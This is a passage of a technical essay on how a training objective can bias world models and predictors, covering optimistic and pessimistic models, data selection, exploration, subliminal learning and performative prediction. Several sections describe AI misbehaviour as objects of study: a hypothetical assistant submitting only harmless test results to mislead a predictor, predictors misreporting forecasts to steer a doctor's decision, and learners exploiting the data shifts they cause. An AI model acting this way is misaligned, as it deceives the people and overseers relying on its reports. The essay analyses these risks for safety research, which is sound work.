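Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, put the objective into the model on purpose. They wanted to remove objective mismatch by training the model and the policy to maximize the same quantity, a lower bound on the logarithm of the expected return. For a single step, with true probabilities $p$, model probabilities $q$ and positive rewards $R$, the bound is

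$$\ln \sum_x p(x)R(x) \;\geq\; \sum_x q(x)\left[\ln R(x) + \ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The $\ln R$ term on the right-hand side favours a model in which good outcomes are likely. The other term penalizes the model for making an outcome more likely than it really is.

The right-hand side is largest when $q$ is proportional to $p$ times $R$, which usually differs from the truth. In the earlier example, a lucky day has a probability of 0.1 and earns 11 points instead of the usual 1. The true model gives a bound of 0.24, while a model that assigns the lucky day a probability of 0.55 reaches the maximum of 0.69, the logarithm of the true average of 2 points. Training would therefore move an accurate model away from the truth.

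Without a correction, the policy's estimated return under this model would be 6.5 points a day. The method avoids this overestimate by using the whole expression in square brackets, including the penalty, as the policy's reward. The estimate is then exactly $\ln 2$. The bound may be loose over many steps, but Eysenbach and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return.

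In practice nobody knows $p$, so they train a classifier $C$ to distinguish real transitions from the model's. The model then learns to maximize

$$V(s') + \ln\frac{C}{1-C}$$

where $s'$ is the next state it predicts, $V$ is that state's value, and $C$ is the classifier's probability that the transition is real. A stop-gradient that protected the value network from the model's training would leave $V(s')$ in the loss, and predictions would still drift towards valuable states. To keep the objective out, the developer would have to delete that term.

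The learned dynamics are biased towards the goal, which makes them less accurate. In a 10-by-10 grid world, random noise moved the agent to neighbouring squares with equal probability, but in the learned model the noise moved it towards the goal. An agent trained this way solved the task faster than one that used Q-learning with a perfect model. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute this to the learned model's optimism, which makes a distant reward easier to find during training. The biased model didn't slow learning on dissimilar tasks in the same grid, and it could speed up learning on hard tasks similar to the original.

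The same kind of error appears in two simulated robot tasks. In one, the model predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's gripper before the gripper had touched it. In the other, a running cheetah was more likely to stay upright after tripping in the model than in the simulator. Both environments are deterministic, and in theory the method should learn their dynamics exactly, because a reward can't make an impossible outcome likely. Eysenbach and colleagues explain that a network with limited capacity can't fit the dynamics exactly, so they are effectively random for the network, and the model can overestimate the chance of good outcomes.

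That explanation is plausible, but two illustrations can't show how common such errors were. Training a larger network and another without the value term would test the explanation.

For the robot experiments, Eysenbach and colleagues also simplified the method. They removed the penalty from the policy's reward because it discouraged exploration, so the lower bound no longer applied. The simplified method scored about as well as a standard method with an accuracy-trained model on three walking and running tasks, and better on four tasks with a robot hand. The researchers think the robot-hand scores were probably better because the classifier-based loss made the model more accurate. The scores therefore don't show whether optimism helped.

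### Models trained to be pessimistic

A policy that learns only from old records can't try out its plans. It misses a good plan if the model underrates it, and it may rely on a false prediction if the model overrates a bad one. The uncertainty penalty described earlier doesn't change the model's predictions, but developers can also train the model to predict worse outcomes for the policy. Eysenbach and colleagues note that earlier work more often trained the model against the policy in this way than trained the two to cooperate.

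Suppose a train was late on 2 of 10 recorded days, and a commuter gets 10 points whenever it is on time. Let $q$ be the model's probability of a delay. A pessimistic developer could minimize the total log loss plus the value the model predicts:

$$-8\ln(1-q) - 2\ln q + 10(1-q)$$

The minimum is at $q = 0.447$, more than double the recorded rate. Subtracting the predicted value instead of adding it would make the model optimistic.

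| Training | Predicted chance of delay, 10 records | Predicted chance of delay, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Pessimistic | 0.447 | 0.202 |
| Optimistic | 0.106 | 0.198 |

With 1,000 records at the same rate of delays, the extra term has little effect compared with the data. Pessimism is useful because it has the most effect where the model has the least data.

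This bias still depends on the objective, and it can only be cautious for someone whose losses were included in the model's training. For example, a kiosk at the station sells more coffee when the train is late. If its owner used the commuter's pessimistic model to decide how much milk to order, the forecast would be far too optimistic about sales.

### The experiment that is missing

Most of these studies measured agents' scores, which can't show whether the objective changed a model's predictions, because different models can lead to the same decisions. DreamerV2's average score barely changed without the reward gradients, but its predictions might have changed a lot in ways that the 55 games didn't test.

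A direct test would be the fixed-data version of the retraining test. A researcher would choose two scoring rules that depend on different things, such as collecting wood and avoiding monsters in Minecraft, and use recordings of players who weren't following either rule. For each rule, they would train one model with the reward gradients on and one with a stop-gradient before the reward head.

With the gradients from the objective turned off, the two models should be identical if they start from the same random parameters and train on the recordings in the same order. Any difference would mean that the objective was affecting the models by another route. With the gradients on, the researcher would compare the models' predictions on the same situations, checking whether the model trained on wood predicts monsters less accurately and whether, when it is wrong, it predicts more wood than there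 is. Repeating the test with larger networks would show whether the effect shrinks as the networks grow.

I expect a shared reward head to cause omissions but little lean, since a reward it predicts accurately is just another fact about the recording. A loss that contains the value of the predicted state, as in *Mismatched No More*, should cause both. The experiment wouldn't be expensive by current standards, because DreamerV3's code is public and each agent in the original study trained on a single GPU.

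## How the objective returns through chosen experiments

Even with its gradients blocked, the objective can still influence the model through data, because a selector usually still decides which observations the model trains on. This influence is harmless in one important case.

### When the choice of experiments is harmless

Suppose a system runs a series of experiments. Each time, a selector looks at the records so far and chooses an action $a_i$, and the world returns an outcome $x_i$. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about how the world responds, the probability of the whole series is

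$$\prod_i c(a_i \mid \text{earlier records})\; p(x_i \mid a_i, \theta)$$

where $c$ is the selector's rule for choosing. The rule may depend heavily on the objective, but it doesn't contain $\theta$, because the selector sees only the records. When Bayes' rule compares two possible values of $\theta$, the factors $c$ are the same for both and cancel. The posterior is therefore exactly what it would have been if someone had fixed the list of experiments in advance. In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst can leave the selection process out of the calculation like this, and he called such a process ignorable.

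For example, two commuters walk without umbrellas under a grey sky. One plans to record three walks, and the other plans to keep recording walks until the first soaking. Both record two dry walks and then a soaking. If each starts from one imaginary soaking and one imaginary dry walk, both estimate the chance of a soaking at 2/5. The second commuter stopped because they dislike getting wet, but that dislike provides no further information about the rain.

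Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth note in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) that David MacKay used an argument of this kind in 1992 to dismiss worries about selectively chosen data. They point out that the argument assumes a well-specified model, meaning one whose possible settings include the true one.

Bengio and colleagues make the same assumption explicitly in their argument for LawZero's Predictor. They require at least one of the causal models under consideration to be correct and the data to be informative, so that as the dataset grows it comes to contain everything observation could reveal about the causal model. They also treat the identity of each recorded statement as a variable, so the posterior takes into account which statement someone recorded as well as the fact that it was true. In principle, the posterior can then correct for a selection process that isn't ignorable,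 if the prior includes a good description of that process.

The cancellation fails when the selector uses information that is missing from the records. Suppose half of all grey mornings are dark, with a 90% chance of rain, and the other half are pale, with a 30% chance. The commuter records only "grey" but looks at the shade and leaves the umbrella at home only on pale mornings. The commuter then gets soaked on 30% of the recorded walks without an umbrella, so the model's forecast for any grey morning approaches 0.3, although the true figure is 0.6. More walks make the model more confident in this wrong forecast. If the commuter also recorded the shade, the selection would be ignorable again, and the model would learn the 0.3 for pale mornings and remain uncertain about dark ones.

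The argument also fails when records are filtered by outcome. Suppose a commuter who hates rain records every soaking but forgets to record half of the dry walks. If the true probability of a soaking is 0.6, soakings make up $0.6/(0.6+0.2)$ of the records, or 75%. Plain log loss then produces a forecast of 0.75, the same as when errors on rainy days were counted double. The commuter's dislike of rain has distorted the forecast as much as if a developer had written it into the loss. The distortion disappears if the model accounts for the forgetting. A soaking rate of $q$ produces a recorded rate of $q/(q + (1-q)/2)$, and solving for a recorded rate of 0.75 gives $q = 0.6$.

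### The bus that the passenger stops taking

Even when the selection is ignorable, it can leave a false estimate permanently uncorrected. The passenger in the earlier example values the harbour at 10, the depot at 0 and the market at 5. The bus goes to the harbour or the depot with equal probability, so it is worth 5. This time the alternative is a walk that the passenger knows is worth 4.

The passenger is new in town and takes two test rides. With probability 1/4, both go to the depot. The passenger's model starts from a uniform Dirichlet prior, which is equivalent to one imaginary ride to each of the three destinations. After the two real rides, the estimated probabilities are 1/5 for the harbour, 3/5 for the depot and 1/5 for the market, so the estimated value of the bus is $10/5 + 0 + 5/5 = 3$. A greedy selector, which always takes the option with the highest estimated value, then chooses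 the walk. Walking provides no data about the bus, so the estimate never changes, and the passenger loses a point a day on average from then on.

Under the same model, the bus is still worth 5 to a passenger with the opposite tastes, who values the depot at 10 and the harbour at 0.

| First two rides | Estimated value if the harbour is worth 10 | Estimated value if the depot is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
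| Both to the harbour | 7, keeps riding | 3, stops |
| One to each | 5, keeps riding | 5, keeps riding |
| Both to the depot | 3, stops | 7, keeps riding |

The second passenger wants to go to the depot. Two rides there make this passenger overestimate how often the bus goes to the depot, but the passenger keeps riding and soon corrects the estimate. After two rides to the harbour, the passenger stops riding and never corrects the false belief that the bus usually goes there. For the first passenger, the false belief that survives is that the bus usually goes to the depot. Both models were trained on likelihood alone, and neither loss included the passengers' preferences.

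Bad luck can also come later. If the selector updates its estimate after every ride, the chance that it eventually stops choosing the bus for good is about 59%.

The posterior is correct. If the first passenger visited many towns whose buses varied as widely as the prior assumes, the buses that went to the depot on the first two rides would be worth 3 on average. The estimate is too low only in this town. But if many people with the first passenger's tastes moved to this town, their models would on average overestimate how often the bus goes to the depot. In a fixed environment, greedy selection therefore biases the model in a direction that depends on the objective.

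The posterior for the bus has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.6, with a 26% chance that the bus is worth more than the walk. A greedy selector doesn't use this uncertainty, but a more patient one could. One more ride is expected to score one point less than the walk, but there is a 20% chance that it goes to the harbour and raises the estimate to 4.17. That would add 0.17 points on every later day, or 0.033 when weighted by the 20% chance. The ride is therefore worth taking if the passenger expects to stay for more than 30 days, or for a shorter stay if the passenger also counts what further rides could teach.

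A simpler remedy is to ride the bus every tenth day, whatever the model predicts. If the next six rides split evenly between the harbour and the depot, the estimate rises to 4.09 and the selector goes back to the bus. If the scheduled rides continue indefinitely, both passengers' models approach the true probabilities and the lean disappears in the long run. One model may still be more precise than the other, because the passengers will have taken different numbers of rides.

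This remedy isn't available for every action. For example, nobody should regularly give people a suspected poison to keep a model's estimates up to date. A predictor will therefore often have the least data on actions that people avoid because they fear harm, and those are the cases where a guardrail needs the data.

MuZero shows a similar pattern. He and colleagues found that its model is less accurate for policies that differ from the one that collected its data, though MuZero's training loss may also contribute to this inaccuracy.

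### When the model is too small

More rides would have corrected the two passengers' models because those models could represent the true probabilities, but more data can't correct a model that is too simple to do so. Suppose the commuter's model can store only one probability of rain for all mornings. Rain follows 60% of grey mornings and 5% of clear ones, and half of all mornings are grey. With a record of every morning, the best single number is 0.325. If the selector rates grey mornings as more interesting and makes 90% of its observations on them, the best number rises to 0.545. Each number minimizes log loss on its own dataset, and recording more mornings in the same proportions would not change either one. A model with separate numbers for grey and clear mornings would learn 0.6 and 0.05 from either dataset.

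Weighting the records can undo the selection. Grey mornings make up 50% of the calendar but 90% of the observations, so each grey observation gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 and each clear one gets 0.5/0.1. The best single number is then 0.325 again.

Farquhar and colleagues worked out the corresponding weights for active learning, in which a program picks examples from a pool for a person to label. The case is harder because the program never picks the same example twice, so the pool shrinks and the probabilities change. If the program picks $M$ examples from a pool of $N$, and it chose the $m$-th with probability $q_m$, the loss on that example gets the weight

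$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

If the program picks uniformly at random, every weight is 1. When it labels 10 of 100 pictures this way, each picture has a 1% chance of being picked first. If the first picture had a 5% chance instead, its weight is 0.27, and if it had a 0.5% chance, its weight is 1.91. For a model fixed in advance, the weighted average loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the whole population.

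The program must give every unlabelled example some chance of being chosen, though, because any it ignores will be missing from the average. A greedy passenger who has given up on the bus never takes it, so no weights can correct that passenger's data.

In linear regression, where the model couldn't fit the data exactly, Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights lowered test loss and that only a few labelled points were needed to come close to the best possible line. But neural networks with about 80,000 parameters, trained to recognize handwritten digits, did slightly worse with the weights, because the weights removed one of two errors that had been cancelling out. Active learning picks unusually hard examples, which makes the average loss look too high, while overfitting makes it look too low. On the digits, the two errors were about the same size, so correcting the first left the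 second with nothing to offset it. On pictures of clothing, overfitting was the larger error, and correcting the selection made little difference.

A flexible network can fit both hard and easy examples, so how often each occurs matters less. That supports the view that larger models are less vulnerable to this part of the data route. But the experiments measured overall accuracy, and a developer who wants forecasts that don't depend on the selector's objective might accept slightly lower accuracy to get them.

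Few developers appear to make this choice deliberately. Farquhar and colleagues looked at 15 highly cited papers that applied active learning to images with neural networks. Two mentioned the bias, and neither corrected it. They also cite a 2019 observation by Lowell and colleagues that a dataset becomes tied to the algorithm that selected it and often stays in use longer than that algorithm. A team that downloads such a dataset years later may train a model on it purely for accuracy without knowing what the algorithm was designed to select.

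### Which data a planner needs

Since a small model can't be accurate everywhere, a developer who wants to plan with it has a reason to choose its training data based on the objective. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) studied which data to choose when no available model matches the real system.

They start with the simplest procedure, which collects one batch of data, fits a model and plans with it. Let $J$ be the expected total cost of a policy in the real system, $\hat\pi$ the planner's policy and $\pi'$ any other policy. Then

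$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi') + \epsilon_{\text{plan}} + \frac{c(\hat\pi) + c(\pi')}{2}\, H\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the model's average prediction error on the training data, $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is how far the planner falls short of $\pi'$ inside the model, and $H$ is a factor that grows as later costs count for more. The coverage coefficient $c(\pi)$ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often $\pi$ uses a pair to how often that pair occurs in the data. If a policy spends 20% of its time in a turn that makes up 1% of the data, $c(\pi)$ is at least 20.

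It is reasonable for the bound to depend on $c(\pi')$, because no method can compete with a policy that goes where there are hardly any data. The dependence on $c(\hat\pi)$ is a problem, because nobody knows where the planner's policy will go until after training. If the model underestimates the cost of a region with little training data, the planner will choose a policy that goes there. Sampling all combinations of state and action equally often limits the coefficient, but the limit grows with the size of the environment. In Four Rooms, with 68 squares and four moves, the coefficient could be as high as 272.

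Ross and Bagnell's solution repeats the procedure many times. In each round, the system fits a model to all the data so far and plans a policy. It then collects half of its new data by following that policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's flights. The bound then becomes

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi') + \bar\epsilon_{\text{plan}} + c(\pi')\, H\,\bar\epsilon$$

where the bars mark averages over the rounds and $\hat\pi$ is the best policy from any round. The coefficient for the planner's own policy has disappeared. The method can still fail, but only if no model in the class fits the combined data well or the planner does its own job badly.

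The planner's half of the data and the exploration half correct opposite mistakes. When the model is too optimistic about a manoeuvre, the planner tries it and the next round's data expose the error. When the model is too pessimistic, the planner avoids the manoeuvre, and only the exploration data can correct the error. Ross and Bagnell stress that the two halves must stay equal when the model class is wrong, because if the exploration data shrink to a small share of the total, a limited model will fit the rest instead.

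Ross and Bagnell tested this on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state, using linear models that couldn't capture its behaviour exactly. The repeated method beat the single batch with each of three exploration distributions, both at hovering and at a stunt in which the helicopter circles a point with its nose towards the centre. The batch method learned to hover well with only one of the three distributions, with or without a delay in the controls. An earlier method that used the expert only in the first round improved for a while and then stopped, which they attribute to a lack of exploration data.

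The models in this method learn only to predict the helicopter's motion, but the cost function affects both halves of their training data. One half comes from the planner's policy, which minimizes the cost, and the other comes from an exploration distribution, which is most useful when it covers the states a good policy would visit. The same loss would therefore produce a different linear model for a different manoeuvre, which is an advantage when the planner has only one task.

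### Exploring before anyone names a task

A developer who wants one model for many tasks can collect the data before choosing a task. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduces Plan2Explore, an agent that first explores without external reward and trains a world model on what it sees. It receives a reward function only afterwards, and then trains a policy inside the finished model.

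During exploration, the agent looks for situations in which its predictions are likely to improve. Alongside the world model, it trains five small networks to predict the compressed features of the next image. Its reward for an action is the variance of their predictions,

$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\mu_k(s,a) - \bar\mu(s,a)\right)^2$$

where $\mu_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, $\bar\mu$ is the average prediction and $K$ is 5. If the five networks predict 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for some feature, the reward is 2.5. Once training has brought all five predictions to 3, it is zero.

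Disagreement is a better guide than error because some errors can't be reduced. A robot in a room with a closed drawer and a window onto a busy street can't learn to predict the next car, however long it watches, so if it looked for large errors it might stand at the window forever. The five networks all learn to predict the average street scene and stop disagreeing about it, but they still disagree about the drawer until the robot opens it. Sekar and colleagues show that the variance approximates information gain, which LawZero's experiment generator of 2025 was also meant to seek. The information gain of an action is the total uncertainty about the next image minus the part that would remain even if the agent knew the correct model. That part is constant in their networks, so only the disagreement between the networks affects which action is chosen.

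Plan2Explore also plans its exploration inside the world model, so the agent can head for places where it predicts disagreement. Earlier curiosity methods computed the reward only after the agent had arrived, when the place was no longer new.

Sekar and colleagues tested the agent on 20 simulated control tasks, such as making a figure stand, walk or flip, and gave it only small camera images as input. They report that it outperformed earlier methods of exploring without rewards and almost matched an agent that received task rewards throughout training.

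Plan2Explore finishes exploring before anyone specifies the reward for the later task, so under the retraining test, a different reward couldn't have changed the data. In an optional step, however, the agent adds recordings of its attempts at the task to the dataset and repeats the training, which allows the reward to affect the data.

The exploration still has its own objective, so the model should be most accurate about the things its networks once disagreed on. Since the agent measures disagreement in compressed image features, a small object that hardly affects those features would earn little reward. The agent might therefore give it little attention, even if a later task depended on it. This may not matter much for a simulated walking robot, but in a laboratory with millions of possible experiments, the choice of what counts as a surprise would determine much of what the model learns.

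Some newer world models, such as Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2, avoid this kind of exploration by learning first from other people's recordings. But people have goals when they play a game or film something. Minecraft players chop down trees because they want wood, and few of them walk into lava on purpose. A model trained without its developer's objective can therefore still have gaps in situations that the people who made its recordings had no reason to explore.

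### Data that another model wrote or picked

The data increasingly come from another AI system. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that such data can pass on a trait that no reader would find in them. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out every answer that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

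The effect generally failed when the teacher and the student came from different base models. A short calculation shows why shared starting parameters matter. Suppose the student has parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher has $\theta_0 + d$, where $d$ is the small change that gave it the trait. On some input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $Jd$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. If the student takes a small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move in the direction $J^\top J d$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

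$$d^\top J^\top J d = \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, neither towards it nor away. This holds for any input, including one that has nothing to do with owls. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this form for a single small step. A student with unrelated starting parameters has no such guarantee, because the same change $d$ would mean something different in its network.

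They also showed the effect with small networks for recognizing handwritten digits. The student trained only on pictures of random noise, and only to match extra outputs of the teacher that were unrelated to digits. It still recognized more than half of the test digits if it had started from the teacher's initial parameters.

Selecting existing data can have a similar effect. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) describes a method for choosing examples from a collection of questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The method keeps the examples where instructing a model to, for example, love a certain animal would most increase its preference for the answer already marked as better. Models trained on the selected examples took on the corresponding trait, and some replied in a language that the examples didn't contain. The same selection worked on models with different architectures,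 so shared starting parameters weren't necessary.

These results don't transfer directly to a predictor such as LawZero's. The students learned to produce the teacher's answers, or to prefer certain answers to others. The Predictor would instead learn how likely a particular model was to have written a given list of numbers, and it could learn a great deal about an owl-loving model without favouring owls in its own answers about the world. The author label also changes the network's input, so the calculation above no longer applies exactly. That alone doesn't prove that the Predictor wouldn't acquire the trait, because training would still adjust the network's parameters to match the teacher's outputs.

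Starting from random parameters, which LawZero's argument already requires, protects better against the effect that Cloud and colleagues found, because no teacher would share those parameters. Bengio and colleagues also suggest experiments that start from an existing language model, to compare the framework with ordinary training. In those experiments, data written by a closely related model could pass on that model's traits.

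Selection is harder to rule out. Bengio and colleagues believe that it would be difficult to choose data that gives the posterior a particular harmful effect, and that such an effect is very unlikely to arise by accident. The 2026 selection results cast some doubt on the first claim, at least for ordinary language models. A simpler kind of selection works even on an exact posterior.

Suppose a company tests a chemical 100 times and finds it toxic in 10 of them. An AI assistant, trained to get products approved, submits 50 of the harmless results, all accurately recorded, to the Predictor's dataset. If the Predictor treats them as a fair sample and starts with a uniform prior, it estimates the chance of toxicity at 1/52, or about 2%. With all 100 results, it would have estimated 11%. Now suppose the Predictor knows that there were 100 tests and that the assistant submits only harmless results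 whenever it can find 50 of them. Then the submission shows only that at least half of the tests were harmless, and the estimate rises to about 25%. That is further from the truth than 11%, but it correctly reflects how little the 50 results prove. To reach it, the Predictor needs a record of how many tests the company ran and a good estimate of what the assistant was trying to achieve.

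## Predictions that change what the next model learns

The assistant that submitted only harmless test results changed the Predictor's information about the chemical, but not the chemical itself. A published forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If a newspaper forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their savings and cause the failure. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this effect in *Performative Prediction* (2020). It creates the feedback route, because the next model trains on data from a world that the last model's forecasts helped to shape.

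### Two forecasts that are both right

Suppose a website publishes the probability $q$ that a town's umbrella shop will sell out that day. If $q$ is above 0.5, people hurry to the shop, and it sells out on 80% of days. If $q$ is 0.5 or lower, they take their time, and it sells out on 30% of days. Let $f(q)$ be the true probability once the website has published $q$. A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if

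$$q = f(q)$$

This town has two fixed points, 0.3 and 0.8. A forecast of 0.6 isn't a fixed point, because the shop then sells out on 80% of days.

Nobody could fault either forecast using the records that follow it, but the choice between 0.3 and 0.8 still matters to anyone who needs an umbrella. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictors can shape outcomes and still make forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

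Perdomo and colleagues define two standards for such forecasts. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have a lower loss on the data it produces. It is performatively optimal if no other forecast would have a lower loss when each is scored on the data it produces itself. Both 0.3 and 0.8 are stable, with expected log losses of 0.611 and 0.500. Only 0.8 is optimal, so judging forecasts by their accuracy after publication favors the one that empties the shop.

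People can react to forecasts in ways that make every possible forecast wrong. For example, if drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast probability of a jam is above 0.5, the true probability might be 0.2 after a high forecast and 0.8 after a low one. A developer who keeps retraining the model then gets forecasts that alternate between 0.2 and 0.8. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) calls this kind of repeated retraining a "cat-and-mouse game".

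### Retraining and selection

A predictor can reach a fixed point through retraining alone, without any reward for influencing the world. In a second town, people react more gradually, and $f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q$. The only fixed point is 0.5. If a developer first publishes 0.9 and retrains on the new records each time, the next forecasts are 0.82, 0.756 and 0.705, which approach 0.5.

A forecast of 0.5 has the highest expected loss of any between 0.05 and 0.95, at 0.693, so retraining has led to the least predictable outcome in that range. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a similar example, in which methods for finding stable points converge to a point that maximizes the loss.

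Suppose a second developer publishes 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 in three towns like this one and keeps the version with the lowest loss afterwards. The expected losses are 0.666, 0.681 and 0.690, so the developer keeps 0.35 and tries small variations on it. Repeating this lowers the forecast to about 0.04. The shop then sells out on 13% of days, so the forecast is wrong. Its loss is still only 0.46, because publishing it made sellouts rare and the outcome easier to predict, and the developer's procedure selects for that effect.

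The slope of the expected loss shows why the two methods differ:

$$\frac{dL}{dq} = \underbrace{\frac{q-f(q)}{q(1-q)}}_{\text{records held fixed}} + \underbrace{f'(q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}_{\text{effect of publishing}}$$

At $q = 0.4$, the first term is −0.083 and the second is 0.324. Gradient descent on a fixed dataset uses only the first term, because changing a parameter can't change records that already exist. It therefore raises the forecast towards 0.42. The second developer compares total losses, which include the effect of publishing, so the forecast falls.

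Repeated retraining on new data still leaves out the second term, but it preserves self-confirming forecasts. In the first town, a developer who starts with a forecast of 0.6 ends at 0.8, and one who starts with 0.4 ends at 0.3. If a developer uses results after deployment to choose checkpoints, settings such as the learning rate, or whole models, that selection rewards a model's influence on those results.

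### An early test of hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether this kind of outer loop changes what a learner does. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data that an algorithm causes through its own behaviour.

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no variance at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and can reduce later error by more. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent didn't exploit this. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies their settings. With large populations,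 learners often exploited the effect, although the loss function hadn't changed.

The second test was a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its past self. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by one point. The learners were meant to consider only the current reward, so they should have defected. Again, ordinary learners passed, but many in large populations failed.

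Some learners failed even when selection happened after every step, before any later reward could arrive. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so it is already receiving the benefit and looks successful. Even with no outer loop, a similar correlation affected Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each action. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

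The proposed fix, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. It reduced failures to nearly the ordinary level in both tests. But in a population of ten with selection after every step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The fix did not work well in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in learners above 60% accuracy, so tests on weak learners could miss the problem. The simulation had the influence on users built in, and the networks were very small, so the experiments show that selection can reward influence but don't measure how often this happens in real products.

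### Would a predictor plan without this selection?

Writers on AI alignment forums disagree about whether training on fixed data could produce a consequentialist, a predictor that chooses its answers for their effects. Rubi and Johannes point out that historical data contain no cases where the predictor's own answer affected the outcome. A predictor that reports its honest estimate and one that seeks the highest score would therefore behave identically in training, but they could differ later. If forecasts of 80% and 30% would each be accurate once given, the score-seeking predictor would choose 80%, while the honest one would not favor either.

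A stronger version of the argument is that hard prediction problems favour general reasoning. A general reasoner that understood its situation could influence its data at the first opportunity, even if it had never done so in training.

Critics reply that this reasoning would support almost any prediction about deployment. A model that forecasts well in training and crashes when deployed also has a low training loss, but nobody expects training to produce such a model. Gradient descent builds models from versions that only partly work. An imperfect planner would sometimes mistake training for deployment and give a distorted answer. The gradient would then weaken the planning, since training doesn't reward influence. Rubi and Johannes add that honest reporting is simpler, because both policies have to estimate the probabilities but the score-seeking one also has to work out what to report,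 which doesn't help it in training.

The two sides also disagree about retraining on data the model has influenced. Critics say this retraining favours low regret, which is the model's loss minus the lowest loss any predictor could have achieved on the same records. Making the world easier to predict lowers both losses. In the second town, the forecast of 0.04 has a regret of 0.07, while 0.5 has none.

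The other side answers that a predictor could also reach zero regret by making outcomes so random that no predictor could do better. Critics doubt that training would produce such a predictor, because as long as some pattern remained in the data, gradient descent would favour using it to improve current predictions over making later outcomes noisier.

The critics are right about what training on fixed data rewards, and the ordinary learners in Krueger and colleagues' first test behaved as the critics would expect. But this doesn't rule out a planner that can already tell training from deployment reliably, and neither side has measured how likely training is to produce one. The dispute matters less for a developer who selects models by their results after deployment, because that selection can reward influence even if none of the models plans.

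### Scoring predictors against each other

One way to avoid self-fulfilling forecasts is to ask the predictor what would happen under each possible response. If people can respond only by choosing action A or B, publishing the forecasts doesn't change what would happen under either. But if someone uses the forecasts to choose an action and then scores the predictor on the result, the predictor can improve its score by influencing the choice.

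*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. In medical terms, treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%. If a predictor reports these rates honestly, the doctor chooses A and the predictor's expected log loss is 0.693. If it falsely reports 20% for A, the doctor chooses B and the loss falls to 0.562. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule, one that treats all outcomes alike, removes this incentive to misreport for a single predictor if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast. The same problem arises when a selector chooses experiments, because a predictor scored only on the chosen experiments does better if those are easy to predict.

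Hudson's remedy is to use at least two predictors and score each one relative to the others. If two predictors are honest about B, neither gains by steering the doctor towards B, because their scores cancel. If both falsely report 20% for A, and one then switches to the honest 50%, a doctor who goes by the more hopeful forecast chooses A. The honest predictor's expected loss is then 0.693, which is 0.223 lower than the other's 0.916.

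Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this competition, the decision-maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, and it doesn't guarantee exact forecasts for actions the decision-maker doesn't take.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately letting the gradient flow through the effect of a prediction on the decision. Without zero-sum training, networks became very accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all actions rose and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Both of these measures kept improving with zero-sum training, which also reduced manipulation that a network had already learned. A version that compared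 two slightly different predictions from the same network reduced this manipulation faster than blocking the gradient through the decision did.

These networks received direct credit for influence during training. The experiments don't show whether zero-sum scoring would withstand slower selection, in which a company releases several models and keeps the most successful one.

### LawZero's rule for later datasets

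Bengio and colleagues treat a published forecast as an intervention. Their Predictor learns to answer questions such as "How likely is the shop to sell out if the website publishes 0.8?", but no training signal flows back through the published value. If several forecasts are self-consistent, the surrounding code chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, and might publish 0.3 to avoid shortages. If no forecast is self-consistent, the code can publish one with close to the smallest possible error. On the road that drivers avoid, the best choice is 0.5, which is still 0.3 below the resulting true probability.

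Under consequence-invariance, developers may use the observed effects of a forecast only as ordinary records in a later, larger dataset, and they may not choose between models by their results after deployment. Within one training run, therefore, neither the gradient nor selection rewards a model for the influence of its forecasts.

But what counts as the past differs between runs. During the first run, the effects of its forecasts are still in the future, so consequence-invariance applies to them. By the second run, those effects are in the dataset, and the rule treats them as fixed. If the first run's forecast raised sell-outs to 80%, the second run must learn 80% as a fact. It is right to do so, but this means that a second run that follows the rule can't detect or undo any steering by the first.

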